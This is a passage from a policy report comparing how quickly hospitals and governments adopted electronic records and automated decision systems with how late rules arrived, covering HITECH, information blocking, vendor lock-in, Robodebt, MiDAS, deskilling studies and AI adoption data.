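Adler-Milstein and Jha (2017) estimated the program's effect by comparing short-term acute care hospitals, the only ones eligible for the payments, with ineligible hospitals, such as psychiatric and rehabilitation hospitals. The study covered 4,268 eligible and 851 ineligible hospitals from 2008 to 2015, according to Health Data Management's *HITECH proves pivotal to hospital EHR adoption*.

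The University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017) reports that after HITECH payments began, annual growth in adoption rose from 3.2 to 14.2 percentage points among eligible hospitals and from 0.1 to 3.3 points among ineligible ones. The increase was 11 points in the first group and 3.2 in the second. The difference, 7.8 points a year, is the estimated effect of HITECH and accounts for a little over half of the eligible hospitals' growth after 2010.

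This estimate assumes that without HITECH, adoption growth would have increased by the same amount in both groups. But eligible hospitals were already adopting faster, and growth on an S-shaped curve speeds up by itself in the early years, so the estimate could be too high. It could also be too low if HITECH encouraged some ineligible hospitals to adopt the systems their partner hospitals were buying. Health Data Management's summary that the adoption wouldn't have occurred without the federal investment goes too far, because adoption also sped up at ineligible hospitals.

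The federal survey also found that from 2008 to 2015, adoption of basic systems rose from 12% to 84% in general hospitals but only from 7% to 15% in psychiatric hospitals, which couldn't get the payments. Psychiatric hospitals differ in other ways, but a gap that wide is hard to explain without the money. Neither comparison can separate the effect of the payments from that of the penalties or the regional centers.

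### The rules on sharing data

An electronic record is most useful when it follows the patient, but hospitals and software companies can gain from holding it back. A hospital may lose patients who can easily take their records to a competitor, and a vendor can charge for connections to other companies' systems. American law calls this information blocking. The term covers practices likely to interfere with the access, exchange or use of electronic health information, unless the law requires them or an exception applies, such as one for protecting privacy. Many cases are less deliberate. Reynolds (2026), in *10 ways your practice could be information blocking without knowing it*, mentions clinics that hold back laboratory results until a doctor signs off, or send every request for records to a fax machine.

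ONC described information blocking to Congress in April 2015, when about three quarters of hospitals already had a basic electronic records system. Congress banned the practice in the 21st Century Cures Act, which also exempted some decision-support software from device regulation, but enforceable rules against information blocking took much longer.

| Step | Date | Years after 2013, when over half of hospitals had a basic system |
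|---|---|---|
| Congress bans information blocking | December 2016 | 3 |
| ONC publishes detailed rules | May 2020 | 7 |
| Those rules start to apply | April 2021 | 8 |
| Fines for software companies and data exchanges take effect | September 2023 | 10 |
| Health department issues its rule on penalties for hospitals and doctors | July 2024 | 11 |
| ONC announces notices to software companies | February 2026 | 13 |

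If lock-in began when half of hospitals had a basic system, and the rule counts as enforced once the government could impose fines, the time margin was about −10 years. Congress took roughly three of those years to pass the ban, and federal agencies took almost seven more to turn it into a rule with penalties.

Slower adoption alone wouldn't have closed this gap. If hospitals had kept adopting at their 2008 to 2010 pace, half would have had a basic system by about the end of 2015, still nearly eight years before the fines. The rules might also have come later, because Congress is less likely to worry about withheld electronic records when most hospitals still use paper.

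There was a reasonable case for putting adoption first, since a hospital can't share electronic records it doesn't have. But the government had the most leverage when hospitals were applying for its money. It used that leverage well to set what the software had to do, because the certification rules applied from the first payment. It required much less on sharing. In Stage 1, hospitals initially had to test electronic exchange only once.

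The government was slow to use the penalties even after they existed. A software company can be fined up to $1 million per violation, according to HHS OIG's *Information Blocking*. Doctors who break the rules instead lose some Medicare income, and ONC publishes their names. Thomas Keane, an assistant secretary at the health department, said in February 2026 that there had been no enforcement actions since the Cures Act, according to Spencer Fane's *Information Blocking Enforcement on the Horizon*. He also announced that the department was sending software companies notices of possible violations of their certification duties. Investigations were underway by late October, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*.

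Complaints have risen quickly since then. ONC's *Information Blocking Claims* (2026) counted 1,792 possible cases between April 2021 and the spring of 2026, or about 30 a month. Reynolds reports that the total had reached 2,450 by October, so the monthly rate had more than tripled. These are allegations, and the increase may only show that more people have heard about the complaints portal. In the spring count, 1,407 concerned healthcare providers and 293 concerned companies with certified software. A rule aimed only at software companies would have missed most of the complaints.

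### Why is it hard to leave a record system?

Hospitals had meanwhile built much of their work around these systems, which are hard to replace partly because of their data format. Many hospitals exchange patient summaries as documents in the C-CDA format, which federal certification rules helped to spread. ONC wants to move to a newer standard, FHIR, which lets one program request a particular item, such as a list of allergies, from another.

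In December 2025, ONC proposed removing C-CDA requirements for sending and receiving these summaries by January 2027. Rural hospitals, nursing homes and others objected that they still depended on the old format and that the replacements weren't mature. In October 2026, ONC moved the deadline to 2030, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). A common format makes data easier to exchange, but once thousands of organizations rely on it, even the regulator can't easily replace it.

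Switching to a new system also means retraining staff. If a hospital had 5,000 employees who use the record and trained each of them for eight hours, the training would take 40,000 hours, or about 20 years of full-time work for one person. Staff will also work more slowly while they learn where everything is.

Hospitals also customize their systems. They write standard sets of orders for common conditions, design templates for notes, choose when alerts appear, and connect the record to billing and laboratory software. Much of this won't work in a competitor's product, so a hospital that switches has to rebuild it. In doing so, the hospital may discover that some of its routines exist only because the old software required them.

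Few hospitals change record systems in any given year. Decisions about these systems are often "years in the making", according to KLAS Research's *Uncertainty on Multiple Fronts Slowed EHR Purchases*. Purchase decisions in 2025 affected 164 hospitals, about 3% of US hospitals, compared with 272 in 2024. Some of these hospitals only moved to a newer product from the same company. Of 44 Meditech customers that were using older software and chose a system for the future, 84% stayed with Meditech.

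The market is also concentrated. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic grows EHR footprint among small health systems* gives KLAS's estimates for acute care hospitals in 2025:

| Company | Share of hospitals |
|---|---|
| Epic | 43.7% |
| Oracle Health | 21.9% |
| Meditech | 14.7% |
| TruBridge | 7.6% |
| Altera Digital Health | 2.9% |
| Others | 9.2% |

Epic's hospitals are larger than average, so it has 56.9% of beds. Oracle didn't give KLAS a list of its new contracts, so the estimates may miss some. Hospital leaders told KLAS they chose Epic partly because they wanted to exchange data easily with nearby hospitals. If sharing between different companies' systems had worked well earlier, hospitals would have had less reason to choose the system their neighbors used. The late rules on data exchange may therefore have added to the concentration, although nobody has measured by how much.

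Lock-in makes it hard, but not impossible, for Oracle's customers to leave. In KLAS's sample, 35% said either that they might leave or that they "want to leave but can't". Others do leave, and Oracle lost a net 56 hospitals in 2025. Most of the small health systems that left switched to Epic, which was already the largest vendor.

Some hospitals want to leave Oracle but can't. Their dependence on a vendor is a much clearer case of lock-in than dependence on electronic records, because most hospitals would probably choose electronic records again.

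### How AI reaches hospitals through the record

Discounts made chatbots easy for federal agencies to buy, but a hospital can often get AI through its existing record system, as with Epic's sepsis model. The vendor already has a contract, access to the data and a place on the doctor's screen.

In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI connected to their records, up from 66% a year earlier, according to ONC's *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI*. They most commonly used it to predict how sick inpatients would become. Becker's Hospital Review's *Are hospitals actually using AI?* adds that 80% of hospitals used models from their record vendor. Adoption was 90% among customers of the leading vendor and 50% among other hospitals.

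That gap doesn't prove that the vendor caused the adoption. Hospitals in larger health systems were also more likely to use predictive AI than independent ones (86% versus 37%), possibly because they had more money and technical staff.

Generative AI has started to reach hospitals through their record systems too. Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* reports that, of 2,174 hospitals surveyed in 2024, 31.5% said they were using it inside their record system and another 24.7% planned to within a year. If those plans held, more than half had it by late 2025. JUCM, an urgent care journal, reports that hospitals with predictive AI were 26 percentage points more likely to be using generative AI or planning to soon. Some of that gap may again reflect size and money, but a hospital that has connected one AI tool to its records has also done part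 of the work of connecting the next.

Record vendors are building AI more deeply into their products. In August 2025, Oracle launched a new record system with AI and voice features. KLAS found that many health systems had spent money on AI that they might otherwise have spent on replacing their record systems. A health system can therefore become more dependent on a vendor's AI while it puts off deciding whether to keep that vendor.

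In 2023, only 61% of hospitals with predictive models had evaluated them on their own data, MedTech Dive reported. From 2025, ONC required companies with certified record systems to supply information about predictive tools, such as how the developer had trained and tested them. In October 2026 it repealed that requirement, along with the companies' duty to manage the risks of such tools. National Law Review reports that ONC based the repeal partly on developers' statements that most clinical users hadn't engaged with the information.

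Doctors may well have ignored the labels, since few people look up a model's training data while a patient is waiting. But a hospital's AI committee could use the same details to decide whether to turn a tool on. Hospitals can still demand these details in their contracts, although a hospital that can't realistically switch vendors has little power to insist.

The repeal also shows that a rule can be easier to remove than the technology it governs. ONC's labels lasted less than two years, while most hospitals that bought record systems with HITECH money will still have electronic records in ten years.

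The rules on information blocking now also affect which AI a hospital can use, because an outside company's tool needs access to the health record. If the record vendor makes that access slow or expensive, the hospital has a reason to choose the vendor's own tool, even if it is worse. ONC proposed stating explicitly that "access" and "use" include those by autonomous AI, but left this out of the final rule, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026), although the existing ban on information blocking still applies when automated systems are involved.

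### Is the comparison with AI fair?

Electronic records mainly store information. HITECH didn't authorize software to prescribe drugs or discharge patients, and a doctor can make the same decision whether she reads a chart on a screen or on paper. The rollout is therefore good evidence of how fast money can change hospitals, but it doesn't show that they will hand over clinical decisions as readily. A doctor who dislikes a record system can complain about it and keep treating patients, whereas AI that makes decisions could take over part of her job.

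The rollout also benefited patients. By 2024, 99% of hospitals let patients view their health information electronically, 96% let them download it and 92% let them send secure messages to their clinicians, according to *Hospitals made EHR engagement gains but key gaps remain* in Becker's Hospital Review. If Congress had waited for perfect rules on data sharing, many patients would have gotten these services later.

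Late rules seem to have helped. Health information exchanges, which pass records between providers, now report less information blocking, although some companies may still do it often (Olsen, 2026, *Fewer health information exchanges say they experience info blocking*). The number of records moving through TEFCA, a national framework for sharing them, is also growing fast (Olsen, 2026, *ONC rolls out new TEFCA oversight efforts*). Since the government had taken no enforcement action before 2026, the threat of penalties alone may have changed some companies' behavior. Better technology and customer demand could also explain the improvement.

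But a late rule is easier to apply to data than to decisions. A hospital that withheld a patient's chart in 2015 can still release it in 2026, but a hospital that handed over a decision eleven years ago may no longer have the doctors to take it back.

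## How hard is it to take a decision back from a computer system?

The US government rarely gets rid of software it depends on. It spends more than $100 billion a year on information technology, and agencies typically put about 80% of that into running and maintaining existing systems, according to *Agencies Need to Plan for Modernizing Critical Decades-Old Legacy Systems*, a July 2025 report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Some of those systems are fairly new, and nobody knows how much goes to old ones because the White House budget office doesn't require agencies to report it.

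GAO's *Agencies Need to Develop Modernization Plans for Critical Legacy Systems* (2019) named the ten critical systems that most needed replacing or upgrading. By February 2025, agencies had finished work on three. The health department expects to finish work on one of the other seven in 2035, when the system will be about 65 years old.

GAO drew up a new list in 2025, this time of 11 systems, which together cost about $754 million a year to run. Eight use outdated programming languages, and seven have known security weaknesses that agencies can't fix without modernizing them. These are the five oldest:

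| Department or agency | What the system does | Age of system | Age of oldest hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Manages contracts | 60 years | 2 years |
| Treasury | Processes taxes | 59 years | 1 year |
| Health and Human Services | Supports clinical work and patient administration | 55 years | 1 year |
| Treasury | Processes taxes | 51 years | 6 months |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Monitors radiation | 51 years | 16 years |

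In four of the five, the agency has replaced the machines and kept the software. The best-known old system is the tax agency's Individual Master File, which holds individual taxpayers' data and dates from the 1960s. It still can't give staff a real-time view of a taxpayer's account. In 2023 GAO made nine recommendations to the tax agency about its old technology. The agency agreed with all nine but had carried out none of them by April 2025, according to GAO.

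### Why replacement fails

Taking a decision back is hard partly because the code may be the only complete record of an agency's rules. A programmer who changed a formula in 1987 to fit a new tax law may not have written down why. Whoever replaces the program has to work out which of its odd results the law requires and which are mistakes.

Few people can still read that code. Both Treasury systems use assembly language and COBOL, a business language from 1959, and agencies may have to pay extra for staff who know these languages. Other systems depend on the old one for data in a particular format, so an agency that replaces it has to change those systems too or build software to translate the data. The agency may also need to run the old and new versions side by side until it trusts the new one.

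Annual budgets make all this harder. Congress funds most agencies one year at a time, while replacing a system can take ten years. An agency has to meet this month's payroll, so the replacement is easier to postpone for another year.

The Department of Veterans Affairs has tried four times since 2001 to modernize its health records. It abandoned the first three attempts. In 2023, after introducing the new system at five medical centers, it paused the fourth because veterans and clinicians said the system wasn't meeting expectations, but later resumed. At the Federal Aviation Administration, modernizing an air traffic control system can take more than 12 years on average. GAO attributes this partly to the agency not always dividing projects into manageable parts. Collingridge similarly warned about large units and long lead times.

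### Does old software keep old decisions in place?

The age of this software is weak evidence that people can't take decisions back from computers. The tax agency depends on the Individual Master File, but Congress still decides how much tax people should pay and has changed the rates that the software applies many times since the 1960s.

Old software can limit lawmakers' choices even when they keep the formal authority to decide. In March 2020, many members of Congress wanted unemployment benefits to replace workers' lost wages in full. Many state computer systems couldn't quickly calculate a different supplement for each person, so Congress instead added a flat $600 a week for everyone. Some low-paid workers received more than they had earned at work.

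Challenges to systems that make or shape decisions about individuals are a better test of how hard it is to take a decision back. Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands all used automation to look for people who had been overpaid benefits, and all three made serious mistakes.

### Robodebt

Robodebt was the Australian government's scheme for recovering overpaid welfare benefits. A person's benefits depended on what she earned each fortnight, but the software took her yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose she earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits. The software would credit her with A$1,000 of income in every fortnight, including those when she had no work. Unless she could prove otherwise, often with payslips that were years old, the government would demand money back.

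The scheme began in 2015. Shortly before Christmas 2016 it was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine. Officials had previously checked about that many cases in a year. News reports of people receiving false debts followed almost immediately.

The government kept the scheme running for nearly three more years. Members of an administrative tribunal repeatedly rejected the use of averaged income, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes. But the tribunal didn't usually publish decisions at that level, and the department didn't appeal them. An appeal would have risked a ruling that applied to everyone. The scheme was also supposed to save a lot of money, so stopping it would have left a budget shortfall.

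In November 2019 the government conceded in a Federal Court case that a debt based on averaged income was unlawful. The Conversation reported that the government told staff that month to look for "additional proof" instead of relying only on averaging. Mortgage Business, a trade publication, puts the unlawful debts at A$1.73 billion, raised against more than 400,000 people.

### Michigan and the Netherlands

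Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS in October 2013. It checked for mismatches between what claimants and employers had reported, and it could find a claimant guilty of fraud without employee review. Many people never saw the questionnaire that was their chance to respond, because the agency had posted it to an online account they no longer used. The agency then demanded that they repay the benefits, plus a penalty of up to four times that amount.

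The agency stopped these automatic findings in August 2015, four months after claimants and a labor union sued in federal court. It later reviewed nearly 63,000 fraud findings:

| How the agency had reached the finding | Findings reviewed | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

The agency didn't assign cases to the two groups at random, so the difference can't all be attributed to the employees. Still, 44% is a terrible error rate for a process that involved people. State law now forbids the agency from finding fraud solely because of a discrepancy flagged by a computer. An employee must examine the facts and reach an independent conclusion. This rule is clearer about who decides than the federal "principal basis" test.

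The Dutch tax authority began using its risk-scoring model for childcare benefits in 2013. Much of the harm came from how officials applied the law to the claims the model selected. A parent who couldn't document a small part of her childcare costs might have to repay the whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until October 2019. Switching off the model would not have been enough to end the harm, because officials could still have applied it to families they selected by hand.

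| | Robodebt | MiDAS fraud findings | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2015 | October 2013 | 2013 |
| Early public warning | News reports, late 2016 | Federal lawsuit, April 2015 | National ombudsman's report, August 2017 |
| End of the automated practice | November 2019 | August 2015 | By 2020 |
| People harmed | Over 400,000 | About 44,000 wrong findings | Over 40,000 parents |
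| What forced the change | Federal Court case | Lawsuit and public pressure | Journalists, members of parliament and court rulings |

These counts aren't exact. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims. A person in Michigan could have more than one finding. The Dutch figure counts parents the government has recognized as victims, some of whom the model may never have scored.

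None of the three governments needed new software to take decisions back from a computer system. Michigan kept using MiDAS for other work and did not choose a company to replace it until 2022. An agency can therefore take decisions back from a system years before it can replace the system.

Most of the delay in ending Robodebt came before officials agreed to stop. Each person saw only her own debt, and the agency held the records that would have revealed the pattern. England's exam algorithm lasted four days because its errors reached everyone on the same morning. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended measures that could expose errors sooner. Agencies would tell the public when they automate decisions, publish the rules and algorithms for independent experts to examine, and give people a clear way to seek review. The commission also suggested a body with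 the power to audit automated decisions.

Three cases can't show how often governments take decisions back, especially when the cases are famous partly because people stopped the systems. A system that makes less obvious mistakes may never attract a lawsuit. The Australian and Michigan errors were also fairly easy to prove once somebody looked, because anyone with a set of payslips could redo the arithmetic, while a claimant who suspects a language model misjudged her case has no formula to check.

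### Changing the supplier or bringing people back

An agency that wants to stop using one company's language model can often switch to another's. Most of these models accept instructions in ordinary language, so staff can reuse much of what they wrote for the old one. They still need to test the new model, because it may make different mistakes. After a dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon gave itself up to six months to replace the company's products, far less time than most hospitals need to change their record systems.

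As with the federal chatbot deals, though, changing suppliers doesn't restore human control unless the agency still has people who can do the work. Rebuilding that staff can take years.

Suppose a benefits agency had 100 caseworkers before it let AI decide its cases. A new caseworker needs a year of training, and an experienced one can train three people at a time, so the number of trained caseworkers can at most quadruple each year.

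| Caseworkers the agency kept | Years to get back to 100 |
|---|---|
| 25 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 0 | Depends on finding trainers elsewhere |

These numbers are invented, and they hold only if the agency has the money and can find recruits. The experienced staff would have little time for cases while they were teaching, so the AI would have to keep making most of the decisions the agency no longer trusted it with. But the example suggests that keeping even a few skilled people is much better than keeping none.

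Michigan's agency reportedly laid off about a third of its staff around the time it introduced MiDAS. It still stopped the automatic fraud findings, partly because it could make fewer accusations. An agency that approves benefits doesn't have that choice, since people still need an answer to their claims.

### Do people lose the skill?

Keeping staff helps less if they forget how to work without AI. The most direct evidence of this in medicine is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). It studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers who use a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centers introduced AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and they used it on some days but not others.

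The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it arrived with those done in the three months after. Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days when the AI was off, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Marcin Romańczyk, who worked on the study, told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him, and speculated that overreliance on AI was part of the cause.

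Other explanations are possible. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening program in January 2022, and the centers used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. They did nearly twice as many of the study's examinations in the second period, so the doctors may have been busier and the patients different. Budzyń and colleagues still found a drop after adjusting for age and sex, but they couldn't rule out every such difference. Advanced adenomas, the most worrying kind, stayed at about six per 100 examinations, although they were too rare for the study to detect a moderate decline.

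A later Norwegian trial didn't find the same effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after they lost access to it. The researchers counted polyps of at least 5 millimeters instead of adenomas, so only the changes within each row below are comparable.

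| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first and last periods in either group. They suggest that both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so the loss may be temporary. But the Norwegian trial can't rule out a modest lasting decline, and three of its inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last period.

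Training with AI might even help. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, reported that doctors who had trained with AI got better results in examinations they later performed, though the study included only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of skill loss after AI use only in the Polish study. It is too early to claim that AI generally makes doctors worse at their jobs.

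These studies also don't show what happens after full delegation, because all of the doctors still held the instrument and looked at the screen every working day. If software issues prescription renewals without a doctor seeing them, doctors get no practice at the task, and new doctors may never learn it.

Aviation is a closer comparison, because autopilots take over large parts of a flight. In 2014, Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practiced. Many had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a moving map. If other professions are similar, doctors and officials may lose the ability to judge difficult cases before they forget how to carry out routine procedures.

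### What makes reversal expensive?

The main costs of taking a decision back are rebuilding the staff, paying them to do the work, and correcting what the system got wrong.

The cost of returning decisions to people depends on the number of cases, which automation can increase. Suppose an agency pays $2 for a decision made by software and $50 for one made by a caseworker. Returning 100,000 annual cases to caseworkers would cost an extra $4.8 million a year. If cheap software had encouraged the agency to review 500,000 cases a year, returning them all would cost an extra $24 million a year. The agency could review fewer cases instead, if people didn't depend on the additional reviews.

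The cost of correcting mistakes grows every year that the system runs. If the software has decided 300,000 cases over three years and got 5% wrong, it has made 15,000 mistakes. The agency may not know which cases these are, so at $50 each it would cost $15 million to have people check all 300,000. Australia's Robodebt scheme has cost far more. In June 2026, six and a half years after it ended, a judge approved A$475 million in further compensation for about 125,000 people, and the total cost to the government has passed A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

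This gives officials a reason to leave a faulty system running. The agency owes that money whether or not it switches the system off, but it usually has to pay only after somebody admits that the system was wrong. An official who leaves it running can leave the payment to her successor, but more people will be harmed in the meantime.

The need to rebuild staff is the difficulty that agencies can most easily limit in advance. They could have employees decide a random share of cases without seeing the AI's answer, which would keep their skills in use and show whether those skills were declining. The Polish centers did something similar when they turned the AI off on certain days. But patients on those days may miss out on real help, and an agency would have to keep paying people to do work that software could do for less, which budget officials will probably question every year.

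## What can public data show about who is ahead?

Measuring the race for one decision requires a series showing how many organizations have delegated the decision over time, and the date when a rule about that same decision became enforceable. The share of organizations that had delegated it by that date shows how late the rule was. Unlike the time margin, this measure doesn't require guessing the share at which lock-in begins.

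Electronic health records nearly fit this pattern. 84% of hospitals had at least a basic system in 2015, the last year counted before Congress banned information blocking. The fines came almost seven years after the ban, when the share was presumably even higher.

It is harder to tell whether rules are ahead of lawyers' use of AI, because the answer depends on which rule is counted. Judge Starr's certificate of May 2023 came early, since only 17% of people in legal occupations used generative AI at work more than a year later. That share had already reached 53% by the second quarter of 2026, so the Tenth Circuit's checking rule, which takes effect in January 2027, came late. Both shares are imperfect measures because the survey counts any use at work, while the rules concern documents filed in court.

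Most public data have this problem, because the people who collect them want to know how widely AI has spread and not who decides.

### A Census question that doubled as growth

The broadest American series is the Business Trends and Outlook Survey. It represents all businesses with employees except farms, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2025). Every two weeks, the bureau publishes the share of businesses that used AI in the past two weeks and the share that expect to in the next six months. In the period ending May 3, 2026, 19.8% had used it, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The rate was about 14% in retail, 33.9% in finance and insurance, and 39.7% in the information sector.

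From September 2023, the bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". In November 2025 it changed this to "any of its business functions", which added uses such as marketing and accounting. EIG, a think tank, reports that the share of businesses using AI had risen from 4.6% at the beginning of 2024 to 10% in September 2025. The share was 17.3% under the new wording.

If adoption had been following a logistic curve, the new wording raised measured adoption by about as much as 15 months of growth at the earlier pace. Anyone who joined the two series without noticing the change could conclude that lawmakers had lost more than a year in a few weeks.

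The old wording of the Census question misled people in the other direction, by making AI use among firms look too low. Surveys of workers suggested that 35% to 40% used AI on the job, while the Census figure for firms was only 5% to 7%. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes most of this gap to the question, and says several early papers took the low figure as evidence that AI was spreading slowly among firms.

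The new question may still miss a lot of AI use. The main European survey asks firms about each of eight AI technologies. In Europe, about five times as many firms use AI for any purpose as use it for production. Applying that ratio to the American production figure for early 2025 gives an estimate that 34% of American firms use AI, twice what the new question found. This assumes that American firms resemble European ones, but it is a good reason not to treat 17% or 20% as the true rate.

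Adoption figures also depend on what is counted. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, but 32% did when the researchers weighted firms by their number of employees. Neither figure measures the share of decisions that involve AI. A hospital that uses AI only to write advertisements counts as a user, and so does one that uses it to decide who needs intensive care. The survey also covers only businesses, so it leaves out federal agencies, courts and the armed forces.

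The survey's question about plans is more useful for timing. The Federal Reserve (2026) reports that around 9% of firms at the beginning of 2025 planned to use AI within six months, and that about that share were using it by the end of June. If a similar question asked about a specific decision, such as approving a loan, regulators could learn of the delegation half a year before it happened.

### What AI companies' logs leave out

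AI companies have much more detailed data. *Where can AI be used?* (2026) explains that Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have each used a language model to match users' conversations to work activities in O*NET, the US Labor Department's catalog of occupations and tasks. They count conversations or messages as use. Anthropic has published a report every few months, and OpenAI updates its figures regularly.

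These logs overrepresent computer and mathematical occupations. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) reports that these occupations account for 32% of consumer conversations with Claude and 52% of business ones, but only 3.4% of American employment. Economists have used such data to estimate how AI affects employment. When Yin and Ogut adjusted the mix of occupations to match the workforce, the estimated effect shrank by 42% with Microsoft's data and by 93% with Anthropic's.

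The task in a message is also weak evidence of the user's occupation. *Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, 2026), a study for OpenAI, examined more than 800,000 work messages from ChatGPT users who had stated their occupation. Excluding generic work such as writing emails, 43.5% of messages concerned tasks that usually belong to another occupation. Among legal workers, the share was 56%. A rise in legal tasks could therefore come from salespeople who have started asking ChatGPT about contracts instead of calling a lawyer. That would also change who decides, but in a different way than lawyers handing decisions to AI would.

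Short samples can also make temporary changes look like trends. Until June 2026, each Anthropic report drew on seven days of conversations. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), which uses continuous sampling, found that tax questions were eight times as common on April 14 as on an average day in May. A sample from that week alone would have made a seasonal peak look like rapid adoption of AI in accounting. Anthropic (2026) also found that coursework fell from 19% of Claude conversations in November 2025 to 12% in February 2026, partly because students in some countries were on vacation.

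Anthropic's reports contain one measure that comes close to measuring delegation, a score from 1 to 5 for how much Claude decides on its own. The score is higher in Claude Code, a tool that can work through long tasks, than in ordinary chats. The median chat that produces a blog post takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produces one contains a single human prompt.

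But the log covers only the conversation. If a doctor asks Claude whether to change a patient's dose, Anthropic can't see whether she followed the answer, ignored it or had already decided. Official use is often missing from the data. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) excludes enterprise accounts, the kind federal agencies got for $1.

### Governments' own records

The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, surveys governments about their use of AI and their rules for it. According to the OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026), 35 of the 36 member countries that took part used AI in at least one area of government. Germany and the United States didn't take part. The count doesn't distinguish a country with one chatbot from a country with a thousand automated decisions. The OECD has published two rounds, for 2023 and 2025, and the second covers only what governments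 did in 2023 and 2024.

Some of the growth between the rounds may come from a change in which countries answered. The number of countries using AI in policymaking rose from 11 of 33 to 13 of 36, and the three additional countries in the second round could account for the entire increase. They can't account for all of the rise in AI use for internal processes, from 23 countries to 31.

The OECD data are the nearest thing to an international comparison of governments' AI use and their controls on it, and they show that use is ahead. In total, 31 countries used AI in internal processes, but only 14 required a risk assessment before deployment and only 11 audited systems afterwards. The comparison is crude, because a government that uses AI only to sort its mail doesn't need the same controls as one that uses it to assess benefit claims.

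The United Kingdom publishes records of individual tools under its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. The standard covers tools that influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly. Examples in the government's *Guidance for organisations using the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* include a score that helps a department decide who is eligible for benefits and a chatbot on a local authority's website. Officials add records as they complete them rather than on a fixed schedule.

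The UK government published its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in November 2021 and made it mandatory for central government in 2024. Over the following 12 months, the number of records rose from 6 to 59, according to the government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). Most of the increase came from departments having to write down what they were already doing, so it is weak evidence of growing use. The American inventories have the same weakness, since Brookings found that the number of agencies reporting uses rose from 21 in 2023 to 41 in 2025.

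*Designing transparency for government AI* reports that by the end of 2025, British departments had published records for every in-scope tool they had identified by March. The commitment to publish excluded the public bodies attached to departments, and the rules allow some exemptions. The OECD counts 131 British records and over 1,300 in the Dutch register. The two registers have different rules about what to include, so these counts don't show that the Dutch government uses ten times as many algorithms.

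### Counting state laws

The other half of the measurement is the date of the rule, and the obvious American source for it is a tracker of state laws. The National Conference of State Legislatures, which serves state lawmakers and their staff, keeps a public list of AI bills and updates it as legislatures act. Law firms and advocacy groups keep their own lists, but they use different definitions of an AI bill, so their totals don't match.

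Trackers are useful for finding rules but not for counting them. California's law on labeling AI-written health messages and its law on insurers' denials each count as one, though only the second determines who may make a decision. Trackers also list a law once a governor signs it, which may be years before anyone enforces it. And they can miss the most important rules, such as Utah's agreement with Doctronic, because it isn't a statute, or the older California law that already reserved medical denials for clinicians, because it doesn't mention AI.

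### Five decisions side by side

The table below applies the method to five areas, using the best public evidence for each.

| Area | First use | Latest adoption measure | First guidance | First enforceable rule | Evidence of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal civilian work | Unknown; before the 2023 inventory | Over 3,600 uses in 2025; share of decisions unknown | 2020 executive order | 2024 safeguards, replaced in 2025; current deadline April 2026 | Over 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some information in 2025; some agencies later withdrew uses |
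| Courtroom filings | Unknown; by early 2023 | 53% of legal workers use AI for any work; share of filings unknown | 2023 | Rule 11, before ChatGPT; first AI order May 2023 | 1,492 American decisions involving invented content by October 2026; error rate unknown |
| Clinical tools | 1995, for devices | 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024 | By 2022, for decision-support software | Device law of 1976, with exemptions since 2016 | 61% of hospitals with predictive AI had tested it on their own data in 2023 |
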